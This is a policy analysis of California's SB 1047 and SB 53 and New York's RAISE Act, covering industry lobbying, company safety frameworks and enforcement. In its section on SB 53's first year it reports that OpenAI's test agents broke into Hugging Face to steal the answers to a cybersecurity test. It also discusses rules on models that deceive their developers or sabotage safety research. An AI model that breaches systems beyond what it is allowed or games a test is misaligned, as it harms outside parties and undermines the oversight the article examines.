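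Open-source developers worried about the bill's shutdown requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) answered that the requirement applied only to models that developers controlled, so developers would not have to build a kill switch into models that others download. The committee also stressed that the bill created no licensing system. California could not stop a release by withholding approval; the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to block it.

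### Opposition, then a list of conditions

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill early, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26 that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (CalChamber, 2024). This had little visible effect on the votes. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and two Assembly committees approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1 over the next six weeks, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*.

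Google and Meta wrote to legislators in June. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta's Rob Sherman complained that developers would have to meet standards that did not exist yet, and that the obligations on open-source providers were unrealistic.

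Investors fought the bill more publicly. Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz predicted the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment. It also reported that Wiener published a letter rebutting statements by the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator that he considered inflammatory and inaccurate. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that the bill would weaken the country's lead in technology. Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders signed their own letter.

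On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, but might or might not support it if they made only some.

Anthropic mainly wanted to keep the state from judging safety plans in advance. Under its proposal, developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, violated its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a poor plan would make a developer more likely to be liable, even if someone else had misused its model. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so a state agency might require the wrong ones. Its own Responsible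 Scaling Policy had taken months to draft, and the first product launch still revealed many ambiguities in it.

One objection to relying on liability is that it comes too late. A company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and one that considers such a disaster impossible has little reason to prepare for it. Anthropic accepted the second point and presented it as an advantage, because skeptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in but would be liable if they were wrong.

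The letter also contained evidence that part of the bill was feasible. Anthropic reported that it had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a $100 million model. It was asking for a law that matched its own practice, which a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would also do. But the extra cost to rivals would have been small, because Anthropic wanted them to be free to write their own plans and most leading developers already had one.

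### The August amendments

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 15 with extensive amendments. The table compares the July 3 version with the final text from the California Legislature (2024) and shows where the changes match Anthropic's requests.

| Provision | July 3 text | Final text | Anthropic's request | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Frontier Model Division | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks | Abolish the division; let the existing agency only raise the computing threshold | Mostly |
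| Penalties before harm | Possible for any violation | Main penalty only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Keep enforcement for missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Yes, and further |
| Court orders | May include shutdown or deletion of a model, but only after harm or under an imminent threat | Injunctions, with no explicit mention of shutdown or deletion | Replace deletion with secure storage | Partly |
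| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | Consider the plan's quality when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Partly |
| False statements | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Yearly statement of compliance; no new criminal penalty | Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes |
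| Safety plan | Filed with the division | Published with redactions; full version open to the attorney general | Publish a redacted version instead of filing it | Mostly |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for access to models and computing clusters | No rule | Remove the rule | Yes |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered from the same level if fine-tuning costs over $10 million | Cover from $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly |
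| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, under binding state rules | None | No request |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | No |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | Required | Remove the requirement | No |

Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The amendments came 23 days after Anthropic's letter, and their most distinctive match with it is that they gave power over the computing threshold to the Government Operations Agency, the agency Anthropic had proposed. This match is good evidence that the company influenced the text.

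Several other changes have more than one plausible explanation. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups backing the bill, linked the end of the pricing rule to complaints from start-ups as well as larger companies. He linked the $10 million threshold to the protection of open-source developers. On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had urged Wiener to improve the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community. In June, a month before Anthropic's letter, Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee to keep working on the enforcement and whistleblower clauses. The appropriations committee, which monitors state spending, may also have had its own reasons to drop a new agency.

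Legislators weakened the penalties more than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic would have kept enforcement against a developer that never wrote a safety plan, even if no harm had occurred or was imminent. Under the final text, the attorney general could still seek a court order against such a developer but could not collect the penalty tied to training costs.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and the state would write binding rules for auditors. Developers would have to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports. Legislators also dropped the clause that limited court orders to cases of harm or imminent threat. Calvin presented this as a return to ordinary California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. Even the concession on fine-tuning was smaller than Anthropic wanted. For a model that cost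 $1 billion to train, Anthropic's formula would have exempted fine-tuning that cost up to $100 million, ten times the limit in the final text.

"Weakened" fairly describes the penalties and the agency's powers, but not the whole bill. Someone who cared most about independent checks could reasonably have preferred the August version.

### How developers received the new text

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent letters on August 21. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. It did not say that it supported the bill, nor did it ask Newsom to sign it.

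The first benefit Anthropic listed was that the bill would make developers more honest about safety while imposing little burden. Anthropic said some developers had no safety plan, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Its remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm occurred. The attorney general could still seek injunctions, and auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", which could distract them from the central safety questions. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

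OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that dangers such as biological weapons were national security matters that federal agencies should handle. He also warned that companies and engineers might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true; Kwon objected to any state enforcement of safety plans and proposed no amendments. The Future of Life Institute lists outside evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's objections, but Kwon raised neither in this letter.

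Kwon also cited the voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House in 2023 as evidence that federal efforts were under way. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) used the same commitments to urge Assembly members to vote no, an example of voluntary commitments being used to forestall regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued that because most leading companies already had voluntary frameworks, requiring them by law would not be a great burden.

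Elon Musk supported the bill on August 26, saying it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. He compared AI with other risky products that governments regulate. The main amendments came 11 days earlier, so his support did not influence them.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, and the bill went to Newsom on September 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

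In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which Newsom argued could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. Its requirements also did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. Newsom wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that could keep pace with the technology.

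Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. Newsom also wrote that California might well need its own law if Congress did not act.

### Did the concessions achieve anything?

Critics of Anthropic's strategy can argue that it weakened the bill for nothing, since hardly any of the organized opposition went away. The California House Democrats who had urged a veto on August 15 acknowledged the improvements four days later but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which thought no amendment could fix the bill, still attacked "unrealistic guarantees" in its veto request, although legislators had replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more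 familiar "reasonable care".

The concessions also did not address Newsom's main objection. Anthropic had accepted the $100 million threshold from the beginning and praised the bill in August for largely exempting smaller companies. If Newsom's stated reason was the real one, changes to penalties and agencies could not have prevented the veto. To meet his objection, the bill would have had to cover some smaller models, and start-ups and investors would presumably have fought that even harder.

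The recorded votes offer only weak support for the opposite view, that the concessions made passage possible. The bill had passed every vote easily before August, and opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though most of the changes favored industry. In the Assembly, SB 1047 received 48 of 80 votes, seven more than the 41 it needed. Anthropic's letter would have been decisive only if at least eight members had voted yes because of the amendments or the company's change of tone, and nothing in the record shows that they did.

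Those votes don't settle the question, though, because the bill may have been at greatest risk in the Appropriations Committee. California's appropriations committees can kill an expensive bill by not sending it to the floor. Anthropic addressed its letter to that committee's chair, and the committee passed the bill with the amendments attached. Without them, the bill might not have reached a floor vote. Even with them, it received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

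Anthropic's conditions therefore probably changed the bill's text and may have helped it through committee, but they probably did not affect Newsom's decision. Some of the concessions may also have influenced Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure rather than on what Anthropic called SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

### How much company opposition weighed in the veto

Newsom did not name any company or lobby group as a reason for the veto, though a governor would be unlikely to do so. His arguments can still be compared with theirs. OpenAI mainly argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and the business coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), also preferred federal action. Newsom explicitly refused to rule out a California law. The trade group NetChoice (2024) had called the catastrophes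 in the bill theoretical, and Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Newsom's veto message reflected the economic argument more clearly. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But this argument cannot be traced to the developers in particular, because almost every opponent made it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had warned Wiener on August 7 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up founders predicted a loss of investment. Newsom's call for a firmer scientific basis also resembles Meta's complaint about standards that did not exist, although he could have reached that view with advice from experts.

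Politicians may have mattered more than any one company. Lofgren and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi belonged to Newsom's party and represented the region where much of the industry is based. Their opposition made it harder to portray a veto as a surrender to business, but the bill's supporters still did so. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presented the decision as a defeat for efforts to hold large technology companies accountable.

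These groups overlapped and cited one another, so it is hard to weigh their influence separately. OpenAI quoted Lofgren at length and cited Pelosi, and NetChoice cited the letter from the House Democrats. The California Chamber of Commerce noted that many members of its coalition had signed the White House commitments, so its letters partly represented AI developers. A governor reading the whole file would have seen developers, investors, trade associations and members of Congress repeating one another's points. On the other side were advocacy groups, Musk, who said California should "probably" pass the bill, and Anthropic, whose letter did not ask the governor to sign it.

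## California's SB 53: voluntary safety frameworks become a legal duty

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It lets developers decide how to manage those risks but requires the largest ones to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Most leading developers already had a framework, after making promises at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

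### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, let outsiders test them too, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

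The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model that matched GPT-4 without doing any of the promised tests. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. From the start, companies promised to keep the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked two years later in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements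 with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple only four. The original seven signers averaged 69% and the September group 45%, perhaps because the first group's existing practices already fit the commitments. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment. Its results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right because the other five companies each scored two-thirds at most, so the average can't exceed 21%.

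These scores measure what companies could show in public. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero for it, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some scores are too high because companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the labeling indicators. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

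At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a level they had set in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so the pledge mainly committed other companies to doing the same.

Twelve companies published a safety framework. Six signatories, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had not done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who inside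 the company makes the decisions. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may").

Wang and colleagues measured whether companies could show that they had kept a promise, while Stelling and colleagues measured how much the promise demanded. The table shows both scores, with a dash for companies that did not sign the White House commitments.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House commitments | Strength of safety framework |
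|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |

The scores in the last column are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Frontier AI has had a few years to develop safety practices that took aviation decades. But a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most companies therefore promised far less than their competitors had shown was possible. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write.

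Many clauses are too loose for an outsider to test. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms others could check, and most reserved the right to decide case by case on major steps such as pausing development. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

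A framework is also weak evidence of how a developer behaves. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although the company promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### What SB 53 made binding

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9 he expanded it into a transparency bill for the largest developers, drawing on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly amended it again on September 5. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

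A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework that describes how it uses recognized standards, sets risk thresholds and reduces risks. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any significant change, publish the new version with its reasons. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that all frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk.

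The next table follows the six parts of stringency through the chain.

| Part | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that sign, and only their most powerful new models | Companies that sign | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties starting at $500 million in revenue |
| What they must do | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information about risks | Publish a framework and hold back models whose risks they can't control | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents |
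| Who checks | Nobody | Outsiders, if the company invites them | State officials, who receive reports but have no auditor |
| Whether anyone can block a release | No | Only the company | No |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Start date | Immediately | Frameworks due by February 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

SB 53 omits several of the voluntary promises. It does not require outside testing, rewards for people who find flaws, or research on risks to society. The promise to protect model weights has the weakest record, and the law requires large developers to describe their protections but sets no minimum. The largest omission is the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company that includes such a promise in its framework has to follow it, but SB 53 doesn't require any company to include one.

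Legislators also left out stricter provisions from earlier texts. SB 1047 included third-party audits, which Wiener said in February 2026 might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions that determine whom the law covers, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would also have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times SB 53's limit.

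### Where the developers stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, near the end of the legislative process. It would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI development would continue while Washington tried to agree on one, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical requirements.

OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom in favor of fewer state requirements, warning that young companies often couldn't afford to comply (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed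 it as a framework that could fit with federal rules, and Meta called it a constructive step. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs) reports both reactions but none from Google, which had asked for federal preemption in 2025.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about two months after Wiener added the duty to publish a framework, so the endorsement can't have produced that duty. It may have made the bill easier for Newsom to sign. Anthropic's earlier requests are more likely to have influenced the text. SB 53 has three features from the company's July 2024 letter on SB 1047: developers write their own safety plans, the state relies on existing agencies, and companies have 15 days to report incidents. It leaves out the liability for poor plans that Anthropic had also accepted.

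The main rival explanation is the expert group that Newsom convened. Its report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener said he was following it. Newsom had just vetoed one of Wiener's bills, so Wiener had good reason to base the next one on the advice of the governor's own experts. The bill also did not come from the companies, since the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors.

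It is harder to say who removed the stricter provisions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Jacobs reports that legislators worked with the governor's office and major companies to address the industry's concerns. These accounts make industry influence likely, but neither links a particular deletion to a particular developer, whereas Anthropic's letter did for SB 1047.

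The outcome matches what the experiments on packaging and cage-free eggs suggested. SB 53 as enacted requires publishing a framework, which most leading developers already did, but leaves out audits, which few of them had accepted.

### When a vaguer promise is safer

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks. Suppose one company commits in its framework to having an outside team test its safeguards before every release, while another writes that it may invite outside testers where appropriate. Both have met the duty to publish, but if both then release a model without outside tests, only the first has broken the law. A company that isn't sure it can keep the stronger promise can therefore reduce its legal risk by switching to the weaker one.

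At least four leading developers have loosened their frameworks since early 2025.

| Company and date | What changed | Stage of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Bill did not yet cover frameworks |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards; "would" became "may" in several places | Legislators still amending the bill |
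| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Replaced some measurable thresholds with general descriptions; may weigh its risks against those of competitors' models | Days before signature |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed its commitment to pause on its own | Second month in force |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

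Stelling and colleagues found that xAI, which had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, now says that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had treated it as a warning sign if AI doubled the pace of AI research from its 2020 to 2024 level. The new version of its framework refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. The company had also promised to update its safety arguments after new tests, but now says that it may do so if it considers this necessary. Neither company explained why it had weakened these commitments, while Anthropic published long and detailed reasons for its change.

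Three of the four revisions came before SB 53 was law, so a duty to follow frameworks could have caused them only if the companies were preparing for it. Competition explains the revisions at least as well. The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to competitors directly, and a company that promises to pause alone risks falling behind rivals that keep going. Some revisions may also reflect experience, since early frameworks contained thresholds that turned out to be hard to measure. Looser wording does not prove that companies became less careful in practice, and Google DeepMind's framework still covers more types of risk than any other in the SaferAI study.

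The $1 million fine is also too small to explain much. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and 0.002% for one that brings in $50 billion. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more.

In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. This is the clearest sign that companies treat enforceable promises differently from voluntary ones. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Separating the two lets a company retain ambitious promises in a document that the law does not clearly cover. That may be better for safety than deleting the promises, but it means that the state is enforcing the less comprehensive document.

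SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Under the 30-day rule, xAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had to publish reasons for changes like the ones they made in 2025, though the law doesn't require the reasons to be good.

### The law's first year

The first prominent accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards.

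OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also act on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. In effect, OpenAI clarified its own rule at the point when it had to apply it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune reported. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

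A more serious gap appeared in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents had broken out to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. It is debatable whether that was deception, and the link to mass casualties is weak. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge such questions without the information a report would contain.

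State officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The public learned that OpenAI was responsible because OpenAI disclosed it.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking through another company's security and exposing confidential data, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no other major developer had asked for changes to the law. A monitoring duty would fill a gap, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The attorney general later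 wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The law's $500 million threshold could exempt smaller companies, and OpenAI was asking for a legal requirement to do something it had just failed to do. However, it had already begun to pay for new safeguards, and a law would make its large competitors pay too. The request also helped the company present the break-in more favorably. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, found the company's claim of past support for the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request because policymakers were only getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

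On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to consult national experts on changing the law, with recommendations due by November 16, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four proposals:

- Independent verifiers would work inside frontier companies and carry out regular audits.
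- Developers would have to get their frameworks and risk reports verified against standards that an independent organization considers adequate.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch" that a verifier tests repeatedly.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would include a loss of control like the one at OpenAI.

Only the last of these is close to what OpenAI requested. The others go further, and the second would address the weakness that the Midas dispute exposed, because a company would no longer be the only judge of whether its framework was adequate. The order came four weeks after OpenAI's request, but the break-in is enough to explain both the request and the order. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure on August 3, well before OpenAI did.

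Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The lawsuit followed an investigation and a subpoena described in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate frontier AI, but does not cite SB 53. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

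### Which parts behave like a ratchet

In a ratchet, each step becomes the minimum for the next and is hard to reverse. The duty to publish safety frameworks meets both conditions. A few companies published frameworks in 2023, others promised to do so in 2024, and California made publication compulsory for large developers in 2026. A new chief executive who dislikes a company's framework can no longer take it down unless the legislature repeals the law or Congress overrides it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Penalties also rose from nothing to $1 million, though SB 1047 would have imposed larger ones.

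Independent checking may also be starting to become a legal duty, but company promises are not the main reason. SB 53 left audits out, and the proposals of September 2026 followed a break-in that alarmed the public. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the law was meant to produce evidence for later rules, and that California now needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The low starting point was deliberate on that view, but it still left the state with little to verify during the first year.

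SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can weaken the standards in its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law also gives no one the power to block a release. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model came closest to such a power, but it remained voluntary. Anthropic was therefore free to drop its commitment to a unilateral pause, and did so within two months of the law taking effect.

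## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign money around it

New York's legislature passed the kind of release ban that SB 53 lacks. Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member from Manhattan, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025. Both chambers approved it in June, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Bores wrote it because companies had not lived up to the spirit of their voluntary 2023 White House commitments, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

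Governor Kathy Hochul then had the ban removed. New York governors have unusual leverage over a bill after it passes. They can wait months before acting on it, then offer to sign if legislators promise to pass "chapter amendments", which are changes to the new law, in the next session. The RAISE Act formally reached Hochul on December 9, according to the bill history at Open States. That week she crossed out the original text, replaced it with almost the exact wording of SB 53, and sent it back, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the June text on December 19, after legislators agreed to replace it, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026.

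### What moved toward California's wording

The table compares two texts from the New York State Senate: the June bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and its replacement, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The comparison with California draws on the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Provision | Bill of June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
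|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | Same |
| Dangerous models | No release if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | Same |
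| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles the risk | Slightly stricter |
| Incidents to report | Include theft of a model's weights, or a model acting unasked, if this shows an increased risk | Mostly those that have already caused death, injury or other serious harm | Same |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter (California allows 15 days in ordinary cases) |
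| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Stricter for repeat violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules | Stricter |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees that pay for the office | Stricter |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 | A year later |

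Cooley also lists a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions dropped from the bill. The June text contains neither, so they probably come from an earlier draft. Legislators amended the bill on June 3 and June 9.

The 72-hour deadline, which looks like the sponsors' clearest success, now applies to far fewer events. Under the June bill, the developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have had three days to report the theft of the model's weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the theft counts only if it results in death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the lobbying in both states, described the same change in California as turning an early warning system into a record of disasters. This description is slightly too strong, because both laws still cover some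 cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm occurs.

The difference would probably have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The June bill covered a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if that was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An unplanned break-in at another company arguably fits, and under the original start date that duty would already have been in force. The final law copies the definition that California officials later decided did not cover the break-in.

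The new revenue test also exempts companies that train powerful models before they have much to sell. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up. As in California, such a company would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it would not need a safety framework.

The final act dropped almost all of the June bill's powers to block a model's release. The June bill let the attorney general seek an injunction against a developer that broke the release ban. The final act provides only for fines, though it leaves remedies under other laws intact. A large developer now has to register and pay its share of the new office's costs before it may operate a frontier model in New York, but it can meet that condition however dangerous its model is.

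The office's power to write rules may be the most important difference between New York's law and California's SB 53. The office can consider requiring further reports and publications without a new vote of the legislature, and SB 53 gives no California agency similar authority. Gounardes called New York's law "the strongest law in the country", while the San Francisco Public Press found the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. New York's is somewhat stricter on paper, but how much stricter depends on rules the office has not yet written.

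### Who asked for the changes

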